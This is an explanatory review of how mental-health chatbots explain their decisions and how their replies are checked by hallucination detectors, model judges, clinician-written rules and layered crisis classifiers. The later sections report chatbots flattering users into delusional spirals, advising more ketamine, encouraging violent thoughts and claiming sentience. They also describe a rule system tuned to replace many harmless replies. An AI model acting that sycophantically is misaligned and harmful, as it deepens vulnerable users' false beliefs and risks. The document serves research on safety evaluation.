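A model can also copy out the words that support its decision, such as "saying goodbye to everyone", which researchers call extracted spans. In a self-explanation, the model writes its reasons in its own words. For the nurse's patient, it might write that she mentions hopelessness, that she is saying goodbye on a definite date, and that a date suggests a plan. The nurse can then find any faulty step more easily than with a row of word weights.

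When a prompt tells a model to think step by step, the model writes its reasons first and then predicts its answer from text that includes them, so the reasons can influence the answer in a way that reasons written afterwards can't. Even reasons that come first may not be what produced the answer. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the example of a model that starts with 10 apples, takes away 3, adds 5 and answers 12. It may have done the arithmetic or reproduced a pattern from its training text. A model learns to write plausible text and has no direct access to its own calculations, so it takes a separate test to establish faithfulness, meaning that the reasons reflect what drove the output.

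The methods differ in how much access they need:

| Method | What it needs from the model | Works on a closed commercial model? |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs for many altered copies | Yes, with many paid queries |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs for many word combinations | Yes, with many paid queries |
| Faster SHAP variants for neural networks | The model's internal structure | No |
| Attention weights | Figures from inside the model | No |
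| Extracted spans | Training or an instruction to quote | Yes |
| Self-explanation | A prompt | Yes, though some providers show only a summary of the reasoning |

A clinic that uses a commercial chatbot will therefore mostly see quotations and written reasons.

### Systems that quote the patient

*A review of the explainability and safety of conversational agents* (Sarkar, Gaur and colleagues, 2023) argues that patients and clinicians need explanations that refer to clinical concepts, such as the symptoms in the PHQ-9 questionnaire, and that explanation methods like LIME and SHAP are not enough. *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2024) describes a system that gives explanations of this kind. It decides whether a post shows any of the 21 symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire, and if so, it quotes the relevant words.

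Their main test set had 223 posts that showed a symptom and 1,112 that didn't. The model they chose for expert review recognised 209 of the 223. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.95. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given 60 examples in its prompt, recognised 200. But its quotations overlapped much less with the sentences annotators had marked, scoring 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for the chosen model.

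Two psychologists and a speech therapist then judged the 209 quotations, individually finding 73%, 53% and 77% relevant. At least two of the three considered 154 clinically useful, but all three agreed on only 86 relevant and 25 irrelevant ones. In one irrelevant quotation, the writer couldn't stop thinking about someone else's death, which the experts didn't accept as evidence of a symptom.

All 209 quotations came from posts the model had classified correctly. The experts' verdict therefore doesn't show whether a quotation would help a clinician recognise a false alarm. The 14 posts the model missed had no quotation, because the model explains only positive decisions.

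In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection* (Bolegave and Bhattacharya, 2025), licensed mental-health professionals highlighted the signs of depression in 1,017 social-media posts and selected the symptoms present from a list of 12. Three commercial models then explained whether each post showed depression. The combined score weights the share of highlighted phrases included in the explanation at 30%, the F1 score for symptoms at 40% and coherence at 30%.

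| Model | Examples in the prompt? | Highlighted phrases included | Symptom F1 | Coherence (out of 5) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.62 | 0.55 | 4.93 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 0.46 | 0.59 | 4.94 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.58 | 0.59 | 4.99 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 0.45 | 0.59 | 4.95 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.57 | 0.63 | 4.93 | 0.72 |

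The explanations got nearly full marks for coherence, yet even the most complete set left out 38% of the phrases that the professionals highlighted. A reader can't judge from the quality of the writing how much is missing. The coherence marks are also weak evidence, because GPT-4.1 awarded them and was grading its own explanations among others. The clinical experts helped choose the prompts and the weights in the combined score, but they didn't grade the final explanations. Bolegave and Bhattacharya use "faithfulness" for the share of highlighted phrases that an explanation includes, but this measures agreement with the professionals. A model could quote every highlighted phrase and still have based its decision on something else.

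### The 2026 suicide-risk task

Entrants in the competition that Li and colleagues organised for the 2026 IEEE BigData conference must produce three outputs for each Reddit post: a risk level, the exact words that justify it, and any of 24 risk and protective factors that the post shows. Feng, Martin and colleagues (2026) define the four levels in *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*. "Indicator" means no explicit mention of suicide, "ideation" means suicidal thoughts without a plan, "behaviour" adds a plan or self-harm, and "attempt" means a recent or past attempt. Nineteen factors raise the risk, such as hopelessness or access to means, and five lower it, such as social support or a sense of responsibility.

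Entrants trained their systems on 1,635 labelled posts by 153 people. The posts come from a larger collection that Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gathered from a Reddit forum about suicide for *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media*. Some entrants describe the labels as the work of clinicians, but that paper credits three trained researchers in psychology and computer science. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84 for risk levels and 0.79 for factors (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A high score in the competition therefore means that a system's output matches these researchers' labels, which they assigned without interviewing the people who wrote the posts.

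The final score is 0.4 × risk + 0.3 × evidence + 0.3 × factors, where each part is a form of F1. A quotation counts as correct if it contains the researchers' quotation or is part of it, and is at most three times as long. Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* that 588 of the labelled posts have no marked evidence, and that a system gets full marks on those by quoting nothing. A program that never quoted anything would therefore score 0.36 for evidence on the labelled posts.

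The best of the 53 teams on the public leaderboard had a final score of 0.7951. Shelat and colleagues came third with 0.7781, made up of 0.8203 for risk, 0.7953 for evidence and 0.7045 for factors. Feng and colleagues scored 0.7738. In *Beyond Risk Prediction*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report 0.8088 for risk, 0.7605 for evidence and 0.5562 for factors in their own tests on the labelled posts.

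Factors are the hardest part for these systems, partly because rare ones count as much as common ones. Hopelessness appears in 745 labelled posts, while problems related to sexual orientation appear in eight. When Shelat and colleagues gave their model the definition of each factor, its score rose from 0.3795 to 0.6172. The same approach scored only 0.4830 on quotations, compared with 0.7787 for a model trained on marked examples. The researchers' manual defines hopelessness but doesn't specify which words justify a risk level.

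In a clinic, these outputs could help a reader catch a mistake. Hu and colleagues' system recognised only 64% of the posts about a suicide attempt. If it labels a post "ideation" but quotes "when I tried last month", the reader can see that the label is too low. The quotations can't help with the most dangerous errors. Because posts at the lowest risk level rarely have marked evidence, the system deletes its quotations whenever it chooses that level. It wrongly put 37 of the 1,024 higher-risk posts there, so a clinician would have seen a reassuring label with no quotations to check it against.

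### What a correct quotation leaves unproved

Quoting limits invented reasons because software can check whether a quotation appears in the patient's message. A free-form explanation might state that a patient has withdrawn from her family when she didn't write that, and no simple program can detect the error. Bao and colleagues made their models quote for this reason. Li, Li and Gao (2026) go further in *Beyond Final-Token Classification*. Their software lists exact passages from the post and the model only scores them, so the model can't return words that the author didn't write. People also misquote, and Hu and colleagues corrected 28 labels in the competition data that paraphrased the post or didn't match it.

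An exact quotation can still mislead. Feng and colleagues tell their model to copy the fewest words that justify the risk level, and a short extract from "I would never kill myself" could leave out "never". A model can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate quotation. One writer in Bolegave and Bhattacharya's dataset used to be highly functional and could now "barely function at all". GPT-4.1 quoted this as a sign of lost interest or pleasure, which the writer hadn't mentioned and the professionals hadn't selected. It also missed difficulty in concentrating or making decisions, which the professionals had selected, and checking the quotation's accuracy would reveal neither mistake.

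A quotation also doesn't establish that the model relied on the quoted words. Li, Li and Gao's risk model reads the whole post, regardless of which passages the system later displays, so they claim only "verbatim grounding, not causal faithfulness". Readers could mistake the list of factors for the reasoning behind the risk level, but in Shelat and colleagues' system, separate models predict the factors without using the risk level or its quotations. Shelat and colleagues also tried to make a risk model base its decision on named clinical concepts that a reader could inspect. The model scored 0.7358 with the concepts and 0.7403 with every concept set to zero, so the concepts contributed nothing measurable.

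One remedy is to show the model that makes the decision only the selected words. Those words are then certain to be all the evidence it used, but it will miss a word such as "never" if the selection left it out.

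## The case for checking replies before anyone relies on them

Citations and quotations prevent harm only if someone checks them. A patient who asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium may take the ibuprofen without ever opening the source. Supporters of error checking therefore want software or a clinician to examine each reply before the patient sees it. They also want a rule, set in advance, for what happens when a reply fails.

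The argument for checking replies starts from the expectation that every model will sometimes be wrong. Huang, in *Hallucinations of Large Language Models in Medical Environments*, describes hallucination as a structural property of generating text under uncertainty, so better models should make fewer errors but will still make some. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, eliminating hallucinations isn't realistic, so the goal in clinical settings is to reduce the risk through layers of safeguards. Pharmacists already check prescriptions for a similar reason, since even good doctors sometimes write a wrong one.

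Checking replies may also be easier than writing them, since Kalai and colleagues showed that pretrained models make fewer errors when they classify sentences than when they write them. An imperfect check can still be useful. If a model gives a dangerous reply to one question in 100, and an independent check catches nine in ten of those replies, users would receive a dangerous reply to one question in 1,000. A clinic can add such a check to a commercial model it cannot retrain.

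### Asking the same question several times

Word choice is partly random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. The answers should agree on facts the model learned well, and will probably vary where it is inventing details.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, use this to score each sentence of a reply. The software collects further answers to the same question (20 in their experiments) and asks a model whether each of them supports the sentence. A "yes" counts 0, a "no" counts 1 and anything else counts 0.5. The score is the average:

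S(i) = (1/N) × Σ xᵢₙ

Here i is the sentence, N is the number of further answers, and xᵢₙ is the result for answer n. If a chatbot recommends the invented drug Anxiolyze-500 and 18 of 20 further answers name other drugs, the sentence scores 0.9 and the software flags it. The method needs no database and no access to the model's internal probabilities, but it is slow because a reply of ten sentences requires 20 extra answers and 200 comparisons.

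A model can give the same wrong answer each time it is asked a question. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that kept answering that 3691 is not a prime number, claiming once that it was divisible by 7 and 13 and once that it was divisible by 7 and 19. The number is prime, and the model got this right when asked whether 3691 can "only be divided by 1 and 3691". SAC3 therefore rephrases the question in several ways and puts every version, including the original, to both the first model and a second one.

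The software compares questions and answers together, because opposite words can mean the same thing. "No" to "Is ibuprofen safe with lithium?" agrees with "yes" to "Should people on lithium avoid ibuprofen?" Each comparison counts 0 for agreement with the original answer and 1 for disagreement, and the averages go into a total:

Z = Z_Q + λ × (Z_M + Z_QM)

Z_Q is the average when the original model answers the rephrased questions. Z_M is the average when the second model answers the original question, and Z_QM is the average when the second model answers the rephrased ones. λ is the weight given to the second model, and is normally 1. The software flags the answer if Z is above a chosen threshold.

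### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how widely a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. The software samples several answers, usually ten, and sorts them into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. The software then calculates:

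SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here c is a group of answers with the same meaning, and p(c) is its probability. If the model's internal probabilities aren't available, p(c) is the group's share of the sampled answers. *HalluScan* (2026) uses this version.

Suppose the software asks ten times whether someone on lithium can take ibuprofen for a headache:

| Meaning of the answer | Number of answers | p(c) | −p(c) × ln p(c) |
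|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid it unless your doctor agrees | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| It is safe with food | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| A single dose is safe | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy is about 0.90 nats (the unit when the formula uses natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30. If the developer had set the threshold at 0.5, the chatbot would not answer this question. But the score doesn't identify the right answer, because it would be the same if six answers had said that ibuprofen was safe with food and three had said to avoid it.

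Now suppose all ten answers say that ibuprofen is safe with food. They form one group with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0. Ten correct answers would get the same score, so this check would miss the dangerous advice.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently, for instance because it learned a common misconception. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared models of different sizes on science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but as many consistent errors, or slightly more. If this pattern holds, resampling the same model will miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

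The software can also wrongly separate answers that agree. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and raised a false alarm. Long replies need extra steps, because two good answers may cover different points. The software splits the reply into separate claims, has a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measures the entropy of new answers to those questions.

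### Testing each claim against a source

Claim checking can catch a consistent error because it uses evidence from outside the model. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a system that checks clinical text against the patient's own health record. It splits the text into simple claims, retrieves relevant passages from the record for each one and uses a language model to label each claim "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". Splitting the text matters because a sentence can be partly right. For example, a patient's record may support the first claim in "She takes lithium and has never harmed herself" but contradict the second.

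The same steps work with guidelines. Even if a model calls ibuprofen safe with lithium ten times out of ten, NICE's warning doesn't support the claim. But the check depends on finding that warning, so it has the weaknesses of any search.

Checking a text's claims against a source also misses omissions, because it tests only what the text contains. A therapist's draft note might read "low mood, poor sleep" but leave out that the patient has been saving up tablets. The note would pass because the session transcript supports both claims. To find the omission, the software would have to split the transcript into claims and look for each important one in the note.

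### Model judges, stated confidence and trained classifiers

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's reply. In Hussain and colleagues' experiments, the judge reads the user's message and the reply, then rates hallucination and omission from 1 to 10. The software flags scores that reach a threshold. Developers can specify what a safe reply must include, so the judge can check for omissions such as a missing crisis line.

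Another option is to prompt the model to rate its confidence in an answer, most simply as a percentage. In P(True), a method Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison, the software shows the model several of its own sampled answers, asks whether its main answer is true or false, and uses the model's internal probability of "true" as the confidence score. A rule such as "answer only above 90%" can use either score, but its reliability depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that consistently gives the wrong advice about ibuprofen may well give that advice a high score.

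Hussain and colleagues found that general-purpose judges missed most hallucinations in mental-health replies. They think a single verdict asks too much, because the judge has to work out for itself what counts as a hallucination in therapy. Their alternative is to ask the model narrower questions, which they designed with domain experts. These cover five areas:

- whether statements in the reply contradict each other
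- whether the names and relationships in it are plausible
- whether its factual claims match established knowledge
- how much it hedges
- whether its tone and content are appropriate for a professional

This produces 15 scores. The software adds the judge's two overall ratings and passes all 17 numbers to a conventional classifier, which learns from human-labelled replies how much weight to give each one. For Anxiolyze-500, the score for invented names should be high even if the reply sounds confident. But the classifier has few errors to learn from, as the researchers' own dataset contains only 87 hallucinations in 4,418 replies and 124 omissions in 3,368.

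### What happens after a flag

The simplest response is to abstain. The chatbot might say that it has no reliable information on taking ibuprofen with lithium and that a pharmacist can help. Farquhar and colleagues found that when models declined the questions with the highest entropy, they were more accurate on the rest. But a bare refusal is dangerous for someone who has just mentioned suicide, because it doesn't include a crisis line.

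The system can instead shape the reply before the model writes it. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Sword Health that does this. When the software detects a risk of self-harm or harm to others, it adds a clinical protocol to the model's instructions. The model should then ask about the danger and offer suitable crisis resources while continuing the conversation.

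When a crisis message is fixed in advance, the model doesn't write it and so can't invent a phone number. The chatbot in *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), which takes people through the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, checks for keywords about self-harm or acute distress. If one appears, the software interrupts the session, displays a prewritten message and directs the user to services in their country, such as Samaritans in Britain. But a keyword check may miss "I've been saving up my tablets", and it may interrupt someone who is calmly describing an attempt from years ago.

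Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*, describe a platform they built in Peru for young adults already in treatment for depression or anxiety. If a user reports suicidal thoughts in the PHQ-9 or the chat, the platform hands over to a person by emailing the clinical team, and it gives the user information about professional help. The researchers tested the chatbot only in simulated conversations, so nobody yet knows how quickly a clinician would read that email at night.

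Huang describes systems that hand over certain kinds of questions, such as questions about children's doses, to a clinician however confident the model is. This rule is one of the few that can stop a confident error without first detecting it.

### Rules that clinicians write

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, take a similar approach in software. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled four rules for a chatbot's replies:

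- In a crisis, or when the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis resource.
- If the user's distress or impairment is moderate or worse, the reply must refer them to a licensed professional.
- The reply must never give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine that it names.
- When the conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behaviour or give a numerical target.

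A language model answers 16 factual questions about the message and the reply. A plain text search replaces the model's answer to one of them, whether the reply contains the US emergency numbers 988 or 911. The software then applies the rules and approves the reply, adds a referral or substitutes a standard message. The same facts always produce the same decision, and a clinician can see which rule caused it.

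The medication rule would block "ibuprofen is safe, take it with food" even if no one had shown that the advice was false. It would also block correct instructions.

Lyu and colleagues gave the same rules to a model judge for comparison. Of 65 replies that already had a crisis resource, the judge marked 55 as needing one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it answered yes for 54 of those 55. This supports Hussain and colleagues' preference for narrow questions.

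When the model can't determine a fact, the software assumes the more dangerous possibility, which can lead it to replace replies unnecessarily. On 500 borderline prompts that most safety models had judged harmless, the revised system replaced 16% of the replies, up from 6% before the revision. The two trainees saw these figures and chose to keep the cautious setting. The system has not yet served real users, and it examines one message at a time, so it can't use a warning sign from earlier in the conversation.

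### Why layers can fail together

Most proposals combine several of these methods. Suppose a patient writes, "I've been saving up my tablets. I just want it to stop." A risk classifier reads the whole conversation and alerts the clinic, where a nurse reviews the alert and phones the patient. A fixed rule on access to lethal means also requires the reply to include a crisis line, so the patient has a number to call even if the nurse is busy.

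The protection this adds depends on how the layers connect. In Areias and colleagues' system, a fast classifier reads every message, and a slower reasoning model examines only the messages it flags. The slower model can dismiss false alarms, such as "this job is killing me", but it never receives a crisis message that the classifier missed. A nurse who read only flagged messages would miss those crises too. If each model independently recognised 95% of real crises, the two together would recognise only about 90%.

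Five psychologists rated the Sword Health system on simulated conversations and preferred its handling of risk. The estimated chance of a proper response to a crisis rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model.

When several layers each check every message, one can catch a crisis that another misses. If three layers each miss 10% of crises, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one crisis in 1,000. But if 5% of patients in crisis express themselves in a way that none of the layers detects, the three together will miss about 5% of crises, 50 times as many, even if each layer's overall miss rate is still 10%.

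Language models do share blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Claim checking relies on the same kind of judgment. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes with this formula:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas unrelated errors would have produced less than one such case. Some of these answers may have been reasonable, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100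 people, and people disagreed about many of the pairs.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. The more accurate models shared more errors. Changing the type of checker may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and a different kind of automatic judge.

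A second model can still help a lot. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got wrong in the same way every time. Llama 3.1-70B, a larger model from another family, consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. These were open questions about trivia and science, which have many possible wrong answers, so two models are less likely to agree by accident than on a multiple-choice test. It is probably safest to combine checks that use different evidence, such as a text search for a phone number, a passage from a guideline and a clinician who knows the patient.

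### A layered system in use

Slingshot AI runs Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main safety layers. The conversational model, which the company trained on psychotherapy data, is supposed to recognise a crisis and offer resources such as the 988 lifeline. A separate classifier reads the user's messages without seeing the model's replies. Its first stage flags anything that might be relevant, and a language model then confirms or rejects the flag. If it confirms a suicide risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person, and Ash's replies are monitored more closely for up to five turns.

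The banner doesn't depend on what the model writes, and the model can offer help when the banner doesn't appear. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier didn't flag the message, but the model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

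The researchers then audited 20,000 real conversations. A model judge flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the classifier had already caught 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 cases. The conversational model had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80. The remaining three involved self-harm, and neither the classifier nor the conversational model had provided crisis resources in them.

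This is good evidence that the two layers have different weaknesses, but the audit could easily miss a weakness they share. Psychologists reviewed only conversations that the model judge had flagged, so the figures exclude any case that the judge, the classifier and Ash all missed. To look for such cases, clinicians also read 600 random conversations. They found six real cases, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. With a sample this small, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5% of all conversations, or 100 in 20,000.

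Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and all the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data. The audit counted a case as a success if the user received crisis resources, whatever else the reply contained. The psychologists read the conversations only after they had ended, so they could not prevent the failures they measured in Ash.

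## The case that false statements are not the main danger

The audit of Ash tested only whether users in crisis received crisis resources, and retrieval and claim checking aim to make replies true. Sceptics think all three miss the worst harm. They say that chatbots mostly hurt people by leaving out something they need or by agreeing with beliefs that are making them ill, and that the damage builds up over a long conversation.

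Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder writes, "I've slept three hours a night all week and I've never felt better. I think lithium was holding me back. What does it do to people?" The chatbot answers that lithium can cause tremor, thirst and weight gain, that some people feel it dulls their creativity, and that patients can usually refuse treatment. Each statement is true and has a link to a reputable source. But feeling wonderful on three hours' sleep is a common sign of mania, and stopping lithium suddenly can bring on a relapse. The chatbot mentions neither, and she may well read its answer as support for stopping.

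Few of the usual checks would catch this. The sources support every claim, and ten more answers to the same question would probably contain a similar list. Even Lyu and colleagues' rule about referring distressed users to a professional might not apply, because she sounds delighted.

### What replies leave out

The most detailed figures on omissions come from Ni and colleagues. They built 2,075 questions from four parts: the user's background, the topic, the situation and the tone. For example, a question might combine a caregiver, the topic of suicide, a description of what has happened at home and a hopeless tone. Some of the situations came from online support forums. GPT-4o turned each combination into a message of at most 300 words, and experts screened the messages for plausibility.

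Llama 3.3, a model from Meta that anyone can download, answered the questions. Three annotators labelled each reply independently, and senior experts settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 134 replies (6.5%) and omissions in 273 (13.2%). The rates varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Questions | Replies with hallucinations | Replies with omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 174 | 10.9% | 13.2% |
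| Finding professional care | 155 | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Living with anxiety | 300 | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Living with depression | 348 | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Relationships | 179 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Treatment approaches | 272 | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 4.3% | 36.2% |
| Other conditions alongside | 189 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Identity and self-perception | 184 | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Administrative and legal | 98 | 0.0% | 6.1% |

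The strongest evidence that false statements are not the main danger comes from the crisis questions. Seven of the 163 replies contained a hallucination and 59 had an omission, so a perfect filter for false statements would have left all 59 omissions in place. Factual safeguards would help most with medication questions, where hallucinations were most common, but even there omissions were slightly more common than hallucinations.

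These figures don't establish that omissions do more harm. The annotators recorded only whether a reply had an omission, so a missing crisis line counted the same as a less urgent gap. The study also tested a single model, and others may omit less.

Ni and colleagues then examined which of the four parts made failures more likely. Raw rates can mislead because questions about suicide may also be longer or more hopeless than others. So the researchers used three of the parts to estimate each question's probability of failure. They paired each question that had failed with one that hadn't but had nearly the same estimate, then compared the two on the fourth part. They repeated this for each part.

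Only the situation differed significantly. In the 135 pairs for omissions, its text averaged 21.6 words where the reply had failed and 12.9 where it hadn't. The text in the failed cases was also harder to read and had more unclear pronouns. In the 76 pairs for hallucinations, the difference in length was smaller, at 21.9 words against 17.1. These averages are short compared with what a frightened person might type, so we can learn little from the test about very long messages.

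The paper's abstract lists tone and context among the factors most consistently linked to failure, but the matched test found no significant difference for tone. Evidence for tone comes mainly from a separate predictive model, in which "hopeless", "anxious" and "confused" were among the strongest predictors of omissions. Ni and colleagues caution that this ranking isn't a test of statistical significance. Tone could still matter, because the matched test may have been too weak to detect some real effects. It also found no significant difference for topic, although crisis questions had nearly three times the average omission rate.

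### Agreement with a delusion

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses his case to introduce "delusional spiralling", in which long conversations make someone very confident of an outlandish belief. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, which training encourages because people tend to rate agreeable replies highly.

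*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 such cases using 391,562 messages from the users' own chat logs. The researchers defined 28 features and had a model label every message. Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts a third of the times users disclosed them. One user died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

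The logs show in detail what happened to these people, but the researchers chose people for whom things had gone badly. Without logs from people who came to no harm, nobody can tell whether 80% is unusual. Chatbots may flatter all users about equally but seriously affect only a few.

Some of this agreement consists of false statements. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and a claim check could flag many of these statements. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated a chatbot that states only true facts to test whether it could still cause a spiral. They intended it as a simple model of a chatbot that uses retrieval but has also learned to please its users.

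The simulated user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are, and starts at 50%. In each of 100 rounds she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot then draws two facts at random. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the false belief, as a real headline about a child's allergic reaction might. The chatbot tells her one of the two, and she revises her belief by Bayes' rule:

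new odds = old odds × (probability of the fact if the belief is true / probability of the fact if the belief is false)

A fact that supports the false belief multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a fact against it divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she passes 99% confidence in the belief once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it. The researchers call this a catastrophic spiral.

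An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random, so on average 40% of what she hears supports the false belief. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot picks a fact that supports the belief she voices whenever it has one. When she voices the false belief, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she voices the true belief, she hears support for the false one only if both facts support it, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). Once she is 90% sure of the false belief, about 59% of the facts she hears support it (0.9 × 64% + 0.1 × 16%), so on average she becomes surer of it even though everything she hears is true.

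The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. The truthful chatbot caused fewer spirals than one that could invent facts, so factual safeguards helped. But it still caused significantly more than an impartial chatbot, even when it was sycophantic in only a tenth of the rounds. Warning users about sycophancy reduced spirals further but did not eliminate them. Among warned users, the truthful chatbot caused more spirals than the one that could invent facts, probably because selective facts are harder to recognise as flattery.

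The simulation shows how true statements can strengthen a delusion, but it can't predict how often they do, because the simulated user hears only from the chatbot. Real people also have relatives, friends and doctors who may disagree with them.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Sometimes a true answer is harmful because someone keeps asking for it. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) might ask a chatbot whether he could catch a disease from a door handle, and it might correctly answer that the risk is very low. He feels better for an hour and asks again. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026) describes how this relief rewards the asking and so helps maintain the compulsion. Retrieval could make the reassurance more accurate without breaking this loop.

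The paper is an early version of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 810 simulated conversations that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the final version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or a strong fear of abandonment. Each user also had one of six aims, such as getting permission for a risky action or having a belief confirmed. The 30 resulting users each talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns per conversation. A language model scored every reply on 13 measures of risk, including an overall score for concerning behaviour from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

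Overall scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. Scores rose as conversations went on, fastest for those with psychosis or mania. Simulated users without a vulnerability received less concerning replies, even though they had the same six aims.

The chatbots' scores varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02 (lower is better), followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Because Claude models had also played the users and judged the replies, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

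To check the judge, 27 clinicians provided 488 ratings of individual exchanges. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and only 0.41 with one another's. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a single clinician, but clinicians often disagreed about how concerning a reply was.

The rise over time is harder to interpret. The researchers instructed the simulated users to provoke failures, and each conversation continued until a user succeeded or reached the limit. Some of the increase may therefore come from persistent pressure that ordinary users wouldn't apply. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns that the results don't estimate how often such conversations occur in ordinary use. The test also bypassed the companies' apps, which may have extra protections.

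For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the conversation logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and had other models write a new reply to each user message. A model judge checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love for the user.

The rate of delusion-related behaviours was 86.2% in the original replies, most of which came from GPT-4o, and 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. This comparison exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had deliberately selected excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, its rate was 50.3%. The drop from there to GPT-5.4's rate is still large, but other companies' models did worse, with rates of 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for Grok 4.20.

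Longer conversation histories made some behaviours worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A model that does well on single messages may therefore do worse with someone who has been talking to it for weeks. For a similar reason, *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues for assessing the course of a conversation. But the models in *DelusionEval* had to continue conversations that another chatbot had already steered towards a delusion, and some of these models might not have let the conversations get that far.

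### What is known about harm to users

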